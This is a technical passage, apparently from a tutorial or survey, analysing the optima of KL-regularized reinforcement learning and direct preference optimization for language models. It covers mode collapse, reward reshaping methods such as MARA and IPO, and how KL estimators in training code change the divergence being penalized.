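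*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves a related result for a model made of two bell curves with adjustable weights. If the target contains both an old skill and a new one, minimizing reverse KL converges to the target's weights and keeps both skills. The old skill's weight falls to zero when forward KL is minimized on data from the new skill alone, so reverse KL is not the cause of a lost peak in this model.

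The other effect is a target that is itself concentrated. Training with the KL penalty minimizes KL(π || π*), so if π* has nearly all its probability in one place, even a perfectly flexible model ends up there. GX-Chen and colleagues originally wrote that common settings "tend to specify unimodal target distributions". In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), they instead describe probability concentrating on a single high-reward region. In both versions, they identify a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers as such settings.

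With unequal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimal policy π* concentrates probability in a way the base model didn't. With equal rewards, it only keeps the concentration that was already there, so if the base model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, π* does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. By that standard the base model fails as well. The mathematics in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is the same, but its guarantee against collapse uses a different standard, which only requires every response to have some positive probability.

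Large language models have limited flexibility, so the restricted-model effect can matter for them too. Dymetman demonstrates it with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are correct if the first symbol equals the last. His policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, without access to the first symbol, which the last has to match.

At β = 0.2, the best policy his training found gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, for which copying the previous symbol is enough. At β = 0.1, 97% of its outputs were 000. The limit of the unrestricted optimum gives about 49% to the six correct sequences that the policy had mostly stopped producing. A different policy with the same restriction came much closer to that limit, with a total variation distance of 0.37 instead of 0.67, but it was correct less often. When β is small, any gain in correctness outweighs the loss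 of variety.

### Giving good responses equal probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the optimum is spread evenly over all good responses. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good reward and picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest base probability. It leaves rewards below τ as they are. A good response y receives the new reward

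r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

The bonus is larger for responses that the base model rarely gives. When we put the new reward into the formula for π*, the base probability of y cancels, and every good response gets the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). In the ruby example with β = 0.1, the reward for "color" rises from 1 to 1.139, and the correct answers become equally likely.

MARA thus deliberately removes what the ordinary optimum retains. This may help when a chemist wants many different molecules, but not when there is a good reason for the base model's preference. In the essay, MARA at β = 1 would give "colour" and "color" a probability of 0.471 each, regardless of whether the writer had used British or American spelling earlier.

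Spreading probability evenly over good responses also favors answers that can be worded in more ways. If one answer has ten acceptable wordings and another has one, the target gives the first answer ten times the probability. When the reward checks only a final number, every text that ends in the right number counts as a good response, and most such texts are gibberish, so the exact target is a poor one. However, a run that starts at the base model and picks its anchors from its own samples, as MARA does, need not get close to that target.

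The reported gains are modest. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the reverse-KL version of MARA gave 4.14 distinct kinds of response in ten attempts, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard algorithms. The standard errors were about 0.24. A forward-KL version reached 4.62. In two molecule-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-reward molecules than the standard method, but these molecules did not cover a wider range of chemical structures.

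### An experiment with two correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and several values of β, most of them between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. Of the runs without MARA, all but one ended up giving only a single answer, usually "1", which the base model also favoured. Many runs with MARA gave both numbers about equally often.

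The optimal policy π* can explain a nearly complete collapse only if the base model already wrote "1" almost every time. The correct responses all earn exactly the same reward, so π* keeps the base model's ratio of "1" to "2" among correctly formatted responses, at every β. If the base model writes "1" in 70% of these, so does π*.

The first version of the paper, including its appendix, reports which answer the base model gives more often but not how much more often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the collapsed runs reached their optimum. Some of them settled on "2", the answer that the base model gives less often. The optimum never reverses the base model's preference between answers with equal reward, so those runs missed it whatever the base odds were. The MARA results do show that changing the reward can preserve variety in this task.

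One could settle the question with little compute by drawing several thousand answers from the untrained model, discarding those in the wrong format, and measuring what share of the rest are "1". If the share were 99%, most of the collapsed runs would be roughly optimal, whereas a share of 70% would mean that the collapse came from training.

### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the training process itself. They consider a model with one logit per outcome that follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average, then

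d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The update to each outcome is multiplied by that outcome's probability. When two correct outcomes have the same advantage a, the more probable one gets the larger update, which makes it even more probable, so it gets the larger update again. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when the rewards are equal.

We can check the size of this effect. Start with two correct answers at 0.4 and 0.1 and a single wrong one at 0.5, and apply the equation without any penalty:

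| Share of correct answers | Ratio between the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 4:1 |
| 90% | 9.8:1 |
| 99% | 30:1 |
| 99.9% | 93:1 |

All policies that choose only between these two answers would be equally good, but training moves towards just one of them. The collapse is slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as mistakes become rare. In the long run, the ratio grows about as fast as the square root of training time.

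Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective and adds terms to the equation. At π*, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response, so the probabilities stop changing and the ratio stays at 4:1. The penalty therefore opposes the collapse, but its strength depends on β. At the point in the table where 99% of answers are correct, the reward raises the log-odds by 0.0093 per unit of time and the penalty lowers them by 0.168β. The penalty's effect is stronger at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 the reward's effect is 55 times as strong as the penalty's.

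A training run can therefore overshoot the base ratio early and then take an extremely long time to return to it. Dymetman observed such a collapse at small β in his three-symbol task, even after he gave the policy access to both earlier symbols, which let it represent the limit exactly. He used exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise as the cause. He attributes the collapse to the steep gain in correctness at the beginning of training.

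This mechanism would also fit the runs on "1 or 2". With small batches, chance could put "2" ahead in a few runs, and the feedback would then amplify that lead. This explanation remains a conjecture for that experiment, because a language model shares its parameters between responses and doesn't follow the one-logit equation exactly.

Sinha and colleagues remove the feedback by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which they call inverse probability scaling. In practice they estimate the probability from a group of samples. If six of eight answers are "1" and two are "2", each "1" gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each "2" gets 1/0.25 = 4, so the rewards for each outcome total 8.

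The average scaled reward is the same for every policy because the probabilities cancel. The method still works because it treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the same update as log loss on outcomes drawn in proportion to their rewards, and the updates stop when the policy's probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

This target does not depend on the base model. For the four ruby answers, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. The two spellings become equally likely, and the vague "some metal" stays at 0.2 however long training continues. Adding 1 to every reward would leave π* unchanged, but it would raise the copper answer's probability under this target from 0 to 0.15. If the developer also adds a KL penalty, the result lies between the reward-proportional target and the base model.

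In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the scaled version covered all four. The distance from the reward-proportional target was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for the scaled version. All the methods also had an entropy bonus, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The agent starts in one corner and moves one cell at a time, so it can reach distant regions by many more routes. For example, it can take six steps right and six steps up in 924 different orders, but two steps right and two steps up in only 6. The entropy bonus rewards unpredictable moves and therefore favours regions with many routes, so even the exact optimum of GRPO's objective would not have covered the four regions equally.

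### Limits in multi-step problems

Conditioning the base model on the highest reward gives the limit as β approaches zero only when each token determines the next history. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) give a more general description, which also covers actions with uncertain results, in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions, in which later rewards and penalties count for less. They prove that the optimal policies have a unique limit as long as some reward-maximizing policy has a finite divergence from the base policy. The limit has the smallest total KL penalty of all the policies that maximize expected reward.

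This limit doesn't have to preserve the base policy's proportions in each state. In an example with three states, two actions were equally good in the starting state and the base policy chose each half the time, yet the learned policies converged on choosing only one of them as β fell. Penalties on later choices can cause this. Suppose that after one action no later choice is penalized, while after the other the agent has to pick the right one of two actions at every step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the later penalties add up to 9β log 2, and the limiting policy chooses the second action with odds of 1 to 2⁹, or 1 to 512. As with the first tokens A and B, a smaller β does not remove this effect, because all the penalties shrink together.

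Jhaveri and colleagues restore the base proportions with what they call temperature decoupling. They compute the soft values with a much smaller penalty weight, such as β², and use these values in the next-token formula with β itself. The later penalties then become negligible compared with β. In the example with the first tokens A and B, setting β = 0.1 and computing the soft values with a weight of 0.01 raises the probability of A from 0.100 to 0.445. The probability approaches the base model's 0.5 as β falls.

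Restoring the proportions for single actions changes them for whole responses. In the same example, the base model produces successful responses that begin with A and with B in a ratio of 1:9, and the ordinary optimum keeps that ratio. Temperature decoupling moves it towards 1:1. No policy can preserve both the single-action and whole-response proportions, so a developer has to decide which matters.

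Outside finite problems, it isn't clear that the optimal policies have a limit. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the soft values converge, but the formula for the policy divides these values by β. An error in the values that shrinks only as fast as β can therefore keep the action probabilities from converging. The values may also converge to less than the best possible reward. In one of their examples, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, the base policy picks uniformly, and only 0.5 earns a reward. The base policy picks exactly 0.5 with probability zero, so the optimal policy earns nothing at any β above 0. At β = 0, always picking 0.5 is optimal.

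## Recovering the reward from the policy: direct preference optimization

We can solve the formula for π* for the reward, given the optimal policy, the base model and β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to derive a training method, DPO, that learns from people's choices between responses without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The DPO loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if there is enough data and the model is flexible enough, but with the data that developers usually have, DPO can fail to keep the policy close to the base model over much of the base model's distribution.

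### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and multiplying by β gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so differences in implicit reward equal differences in reward. Here is the calculation for the ruby example at β = 0.1, where β log Z is 0.931:

| Response | Base probability | π* | Implicit reward | With 0.931 added |
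|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, "colour" | 0.40 | 0.798 | 0.069 | 1 |
| Chromium, "color" | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.069 | 1 |
| Copper, "color" | 0.30 | 0.00003 | −0.931 | 0 |
| Some metal, "color" | 0.20 | 0.0027 | −0.431 | 0.5 |

The implicit rewards of the correct answers exceed that of the copper answer by 1 and that of the "some metal" answer by 0.5, as the true rewards do. The policy almost never produces the copper answer, but we can compute its implicit reward without sampling it, because a language model can compute the probability of any response we give it.

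Implicit rewards aren't comparable across prompts. If the base model already gave the correct answer to another question every time, the optimal policy would leave that answer's probability at 1. Its implicit reward would then be 0, even though its true reward was also 1.

### Which quantities determine which

With β known, any two of the policy, the base model and the reward determine the third, except for the constant in the reward:

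| Known | What follows |
|---|---|
| Base model and reward | The optimal policy |
| Optimal policy and base model | The reward, up to a constant for each prompt |
| Optimal policy and reward | The base model |
| Optimal policy alone | Neither the base model nor the reward |

We can recover the base model by multiplying the optimal policy by exp(−r/β) and renormalizing. In the ruby example, this returns the original probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. Given the reward, the exact optimum therefore preserves all the information in the base model's distribution at any β above 0, including how often the base model named copper. In practice, a small β makes this calculation unreliable because it magnifies errors in the reward as well as accidental differences between rewards.

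We can't recover the reward from the trained policy without knowing the base model. If we multiply the base probabilities by exp(g(y)), for any function g, and subtract βg(y) from the reward, the product π_ref exp(r/β) stays the same, and so does the optimal policy. For example, if a model trained with β = 0.1 produces "colour" and "color" in a 4:1 ratio, the base model could have had the same ratio and the rewards could be equal, or the base model could have produced both spellings equally often and the reward could be 0.139 higher for "colour". Both cases give the same trained policy, so no amount of text sampled from it would distinguish them.

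For the same reason, an implicit reward is not evidence that training succeeded. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues observe that every language model is optimal for some reward. An unsuccessful run therefore also produces a model with an implicit reward, which may differ from the intended one.

### From choices to a loss

DPO needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ is

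P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The difference in reward between two answers is therefore the log-odds that judges prefer the first to the second. In the ruby example, judges would prefer a chromium answer to the copper answer 73.1% of the time and to "some metal" 62.2% of the time. If they compared the two spellings of the correct answer, they would choose each half the time.

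Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to such choices before training the policy. The loss for a comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ).

DPO combines the two stages by replacing each reward in this loss with β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This makes the method practical, because computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy under training:

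L(π) = −E log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The loss does not include a KL penalty, but the weighting in its gradient can hold the policy near the base model. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, with a strength equal to β times the probability of the opposite choice under the current implicit rewards.

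Suppose the implicit rewards match the true ones for the chromium and copper answers. Chromium wins 73.1% of the comparisons, and each win pushes the policy toward chromium with strength 0.269β. Copper wins the other 26.9%, and each win pushes the policy toward copper with strength 0.731β. The two effects cancel, so the policy stops moving. The judges who chose copper keep its probability from falling to zero.

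### When DPO has the same optimum

For each pair of responses, the DPO loss is a log loss on the judges' choice. Log loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest only when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the difference in implicit reward between the two responses must equal the difference in true reward. The ratio of their probabilities then equals its value under π*.

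If the comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through a chain, they fix all the ratios. Since probabilities must sum to 1, π* is then the only solution. For the four answers about rubies, three pairs can be enough if we know each pair's preference probability exactly. Judges split evenly between the two correct answers, so DPO trains the policy to keep the base model's 4:1 ratio between them.

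A real network can't represent every distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO still finds the RLHF optimum if some setting of the network's parameters has the true reward as its implicit reward.

In the first experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. No policy can earn more reward than π* at the same divergence, so this version of PPO must have fallen short of the optimum, though DPO may have too.

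An exactly optimal policy can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, so it can look like a failure if we check only which response is more probable. Suppose the base model gives the rejected response 99 times the probability of the preferred one, and judges choose the preferred one 90% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the preferred response's odds by 9, so the rejected response is still 11 times as likely. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how often the policy raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the base model. They note that raising this ratio doesn't guarantee better responses.

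### The implicit reward of a token

A response's log-ratio to the base model is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so each token has an implicit reward too. If the reward comes only at the end, the next-token formula gives

β log( π*(a|h) / π_ref(a|h) ) = V(h,a) − V(h).

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, the amount by which choosing it changes the best score still available. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, the base model succeeded 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. At β = 1, the soft value is 0.620 at the start, 0.159 after A and 0.935 after B. The advantage is therefore −0.461 for A and 0.315 for B.

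If the response then succeeds, the remaining tokens contribute 0.841 after A and 0.065 after B. The total is 0.380 in both cases, which is the reward of 1 minus the initial soft value. Two equally good responses thus have the same total implicit reward, but it is divided differently among their tokens. The negative value for A means that the base model usually fails after A, not that A is wrong.

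Token rewards are also harder to identify than rewards for whole responses, because the optimal policy depends only on each response's total reward, not on how that total is divided among tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same is true of the predicted preferences, as long as the compared responses start from the same prompt and end in a terminal state. The advantage is therefore only one of many equivalent token rewards.

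They looked at these token rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly on the tokens containing these two errors, although the training data only compared whole summaries. This is a qualitative result from selected examples. With limited data, the comparisons constrain only the sums of token rewards over whole responses, so how each sum is divided among the tokens depends on how the network generalizes.

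### Preferences that always go the same way

If judges prefer one response 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is log 9, or 2.197, and the optimum adds 2.197/β to the base log-odds. As the preference approaches certainty, the reward difference grows without limit:

| Judges prefer the first response | Reward difference | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.1 with IPO |
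|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 1.5 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 9 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite | 148 |

In the last row, nobody ever chooses the rejected response, so DPO's loss keeps falling as that response's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of β and however common the response was under the base model. Azar and colleagues (2023) identified this problem, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes as overfitting to the preferences at the expense of the KL penalty. A separate reward model could also fit these choices perfectly only if the difference in reward between the two responses were infinite, but a developer can limit the model's output before training the policy.

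This can happen even when judges would not all agree. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. When a pair is compared only once, the winner's observed win rate is 100%. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) objects that DPO treats such labels as certain even though people's choices vary over time and with context.

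Suppose a dataset contains a single comparison between the two correct answers about rubies. Judges have no preference between the spellings, so the label is effectively random. The optimal policy for the true preferences keeps the base model's 4:1 ratio, but the DPO loss on this one label is lowest when the policy never produces the losing spelling. DPO can therefore erase the base ratio between equally preferred responses.

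Two things limit the damage in practice. A network that can't memorize individual comparisons has to treat similar ones alike, so the chance outcomes of individual comparisons average out over many prompts. Training also stops before the difference becomes infinite. If each response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient, the difference in implicit reward takes about 8,100 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 1. But at β = 0.1, a difference of 1 already multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the final ratio depends heavily on when training stops.

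Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. Its reward is the probability that a response beats another drawn from a chosen distribution μ, and the objective subtracts β times the usual KL divergence. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, with this win rate in place of r. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, IPO cannot multiply the base model's odds of one response over another by more than exp(1/β). *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the explicit solution to study how the choice of μ affects the result.

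The last column of the table assumes that μ gives each of the two responses a probability of one half. A response that always beats the other then has a win rate of 0.75, since it ties with itself, and the other has 0.25. The difference of 0.5 gives a factor of e⁵, or about 148. IPO also keeps the base ratio between responses with equal win rates.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by a fixed margin, so exceeding the margin also raises the loss. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes this margin as 1, while the half-and-half choice of opponents above corresponds to 1/2. Doubling the margin has the same effect as halving β.

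IPO bounds the damage from a single label but doesn't remove it. With a margin of 1/2 and β = 0.1, one randomly chosen label would change the ratio between the spellings from 4:1 to about 594:1 or 1:37. Repeated comparisons with evenly split labels would bring it back to 4:1.

### Responses outside the comparisons

The KL penalty applies to any response the policy produces, but DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Within each pair, it depends only on how the policy-to-reference probability ratio of the preferred response compares with that of the rejected one.

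Suppose all the comparisons for the ruby prompt are between the "colour" answer and the copper answer, and there are enough of them to reveal the true preference. At β = 0.1, minimizing the DPO loss then fixes the ratio of these two answers' probabilities at about 29,400:1. A policy can reach the lowest possible loss while answering "some metal" 99% of the time, as long as it divides the remaining 1% between the two compared answers in that ratio. This policy scores only 0.35 on the KL-regularized objective, compared with 0.60 for the unchanged base model and 0.93 for π*.

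*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes the same criticism of IPO. Controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities doesn't keep either probability close to its base value, and with too few comparisons the loss has many optima.

Starting from the base model helps preserve its distribution over unseen responses, which the loss does not do. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would leave the logits of unseen responses unchanged, so those responses would keep their base probability ratios to one another. But a language model shares parameters between responses, so training on one pair can change the relative probabilities of other responses.

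Developers have often noticed that the preferred responses become less likely during DPO. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) explains why this can happen even at the correct optimum. The implicit reward, averaged over the base model's own responses, is −β KL(π_ref || π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the base model. For the rubies at β = 0.1, the average is −0.331. Many developers first fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses. If the base model then matches the distribution of those responses, any policy that differs from it must give them a lower average log-probability.

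When a response is less likely under π* than under the base model, the probability it lost has gone to responses with higher rewards. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but both can become less likely, and the probability they lose can go to responses that no judge has seen. A fall in the preferred response's likelihood is therefore not in itself a sign of failure, but a developer should check which responses have become more likely.

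Song and colleagues (2024) studied how much data is needed to rule out such outcomes. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary, methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need data that covers the responses of every candidate policy. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only for the optimal policy, because it samples from the current policy. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed data and adds a KL penalty calculated from fresh samples. The policy that mostly answers "some metal" would then be penalized for that answer.

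### When the model cannot represent the reward

Full coverage doesn't help if the network can't represent a policy with the right implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the network can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

In their example, a prompt has a good response with reward 2, a fair one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0, and the base model gives each of them probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, θ, which raises the fair response's logit and lowers the good response's logit by the same amount. The poor response's logit stays fixed. If nearly all comparisons are between the fair and poor responses, DPO increases θ to raise the fair response's logit and match the judges' preference for it, which also makes the good response less likely.

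Gopalan and colleagues prove that this can happen when β is large, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. The same happens at β = 1:

| Training | θ | Probability of the good response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, comparing only fair and poor | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty | −1.00 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

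With the same rewards, base model and β, DPO produces a policy that is worse than the base model in one case and better in the other. Maximizing the KL-regularized objective directly cannot lower the expected reward below the base model's, because the base model is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. To stop them from absorbing everything, the loss penalizes adjustments that would change the direction in which RLHF moves the base model. In the example, the permitted adjustments are equal for the good and fair responses, so only θ can account for the difference between them. AuxDPO then finds θ = −0.5/β if the data includes enough comparisons to separate θ from the adjustments.

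At β = 1, this raises the expected reward to 1.20, still below the 1.42 the policy could reach. The method relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays near the base model.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The base model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. When they trained on examples from MMLU-Pro, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results suggest that AuxDPO is useful, but accuracy doesn't measure how close the trained models came to their KL-regularized optima.

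### Inconsistent choices, noise and margins

A larger network can't solve the problem if no reward explains the judges' choices. Wills and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Suppose judges prefer a chromium answer to "some metal" 90% of the time, and "some metal" to copper 90% of the time. The model then implies that they prefer chromium to copper with odds of 81:1, or 98.8% of the time. If they do so only 90% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three preferences, even though the judges rank the answers consistently.

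If each pair appears equally often, DPO's best fit predicts preferences of 84%, 84% and 96%. Wills and colleagues prove that increasing a network's capacity can remove the error due to a limited model, but not the error due to assuming Bradley–Terry preferences. Ordinary RLHF has the same limitation when its reward model makes this assumption.

The recovered reward also depends on how reliably people judge. Khorasani and colleagues point out that people's choices determine only the reward difference divided by the noise in their judgements. If judgements on an ambiguous prompt are twice as noisy as on others, DPO recovers only half the reward difference, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling β for that prompt.

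The method also uses how strongly each judge preferred the winner, and requires a larger margin between the implicit rewards when the preference is stronger. A separate network estimates a noise scale for each prompt. A single comparison can't identify that scale, so the network learns from all prompts together. The estimated scale may therefore reflect other errors besides noisy judgements.

Margins also change the optimum. Suppose judges choose one response 90% of the time and every comparison has a margin of 1, whichever response wins. The loss is then lowest at an implicit reward difference of 3.10 instead of 2.20, and at β = 1 the policy multiplies the base odds by 22 instead of 9. If one response always wins, the best difference is still infinite, so this kind of margin doesn't solve the problem IPO addresses.

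The strongest version of the method also divides each response's log-ratio by its length. With Llama 3.1 8B, this version beat DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 test prompts and 65% on 800. A reward model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half. Since this version combines margins, noise scales and length normalization, the win rates don't show what the margins contribute alone.

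## Checking that the training loss has this optimum

A loss with a KL term can have an optimum other than π*, depending on the direction of the divergence, how the code estimates it, how the algorithm scales the rewards, and which model serves as the reference. The table gives the optimum of each common loss for a single prompt, treating the whole response as one choice.

| Training loss | Optimum | Do tied responses keep their base ratio? |
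|---|---|---|
| Reward minus β × reverse KL | π_ref exp(r/β) / Z | Yes |
| Reward minus β × forward KL | β π_ref / (Λ − r) | Yes |
| Reverse KL plus an entropy bonus of weight η | Proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) exp(r/(β+η)) | No, they become more equal |
| Rewards normalized within a group, reverse KL | π* for the expected normalized reward | Yes |
| k exact rounds, resetting the reference after each | π_ref exp(kr/β), renormalized | Yes |
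| KL penalty among correct responses only | Base model conditioned on a correct response | Yes |
| Log loss on demonstrations | The demonstrator's distribution | Only if the demonstrator has the same ratio |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | Base model, tilted towards responses that the demonstrations make likelier | Only if the demonstrations favor them equally |

The same test works for most of these losses. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually sample responses from the current policy, multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by some number, and average the results. Let c(y) be the expected value of that number for response y. If each response has its own logit, the logit of y changes at the rate π(y)(c(y) − c̄), where c̄ is the policy's average of c. Training therefore stops only when c(y) is the same for every response that still has nonzero probability.

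For reward minus reverse KL, c(y) is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If we set this equal to a constant and solve for π, we get π*. To check another loss, we can work out its c(y) and do the same.

### A penalty in the other direction

The forward-KL penalty is β KL(π_ref || π), with the base model first. Its c(y) is r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). Calling the constant Λ and solving gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

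GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this is the optimum if the base model can give a response with the highest reward. Λ is the one number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tied responses have the same denominator, so they keep their base ratio. The ruby example shows where the two optima differ:

| Response | Base | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
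|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, "colour" | 0.40 | 0.547 | 0.535 | 0.798 | 0.748 |
| Chromium, "color" | 0.10 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| Copper, "color" | 0.30 | 0.151 | 0.172 | 0.00003 | 0.028 |
| Some metal, "color" | 0.20 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.0027 | 0.036 |

At β = 1 the two optima are almost the same. At β = 0.1 the copper answer is about a thousand times as likely under the forward penalty as under the reverse penalty, because the forward penalty makes the probability of a wrong answer fall roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially in 1/β. Accidental differences in reward also change the distribution less under the forward penalty. If "color" earned 0.01 more reward than "colour" at β = 0.001, the odds in favor of "color" would be about 24:1 at the forward optimum and 5,500:1 at the reverse optimum.

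The forward penalty is much weaker protection against responses that the base model rarely gives. For rewards of 1 and 0, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimal success rate as

½ [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ],

where q is the base model's success rate. Take the earlier example of a proof that the base model produces once in a billion attempts. At β = 0.1, the reverse optimum produces it about once in 45,000 attempts, but the forward optimum produces it 90% of the time. Forward KL penalizes only the loss of probability from the base model's usual responses. Cutting them all to a tenth costs β log 10, or 0.23, and gains 0.9 in reward.

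The forward optimum can even include responses that the base model never gives, if they have higher rewards than all the others. Suppose the base model always gives one response, with reward 0, and another response has reward 1. At β = 0.1, the forward optimum gives the new response 90% of the time, whereas π* never gives it.

### Code that penalizes the wrong divergence

Computing the reverse KL exactly would require a sum over all responses, so training code estimates it from samples. A popular estimate, known as k3, is w − 1 − log w, where w = π_ref(y)/π(y). It is never negative, and its average over responses sampled from π equals KL(π || π_ref).

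Its gradient is another matter. When the code adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it, the sampled responses stay fixed and only the formula changes. The gradient of w is −w ∇ log π(y), and the gradient of −log w is ∇ log π(y), so

∇k3 = (1 − w) ∇ log π(y).

Averaged over the policy's responses, the first part vanishes, because probabilities always sum to 1. The second part becomes

−Σ π(y) (π_ref(y)/π(y)) ∇ log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y),

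which is the gradient of KL(π_ref || π). The code reports the reverse KL but trains with the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues credit Tang and Munos (2025) with the observation that GRPO may have penalized the forward KL in this way by accident.

When the policy answers A 80% of the time and the base model answers A 50% of the time, k3 averages 0.193, which equals the reverse KL. But k3's average gradient pushes A's logit down at a rate of 0.30β, while the reverse KL's gradient would push it down at 0.22β.

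The same derivation works for the other usual estimates:

| What the code does | Contribution to c(y) | Divergence it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, as a fixed number | −β log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL |
| Adds β log(π/π_ref) to the loss (k1) | −β | None |
| Adds β/2 times the squared log-ratio to the loss (k2) | −β log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL |
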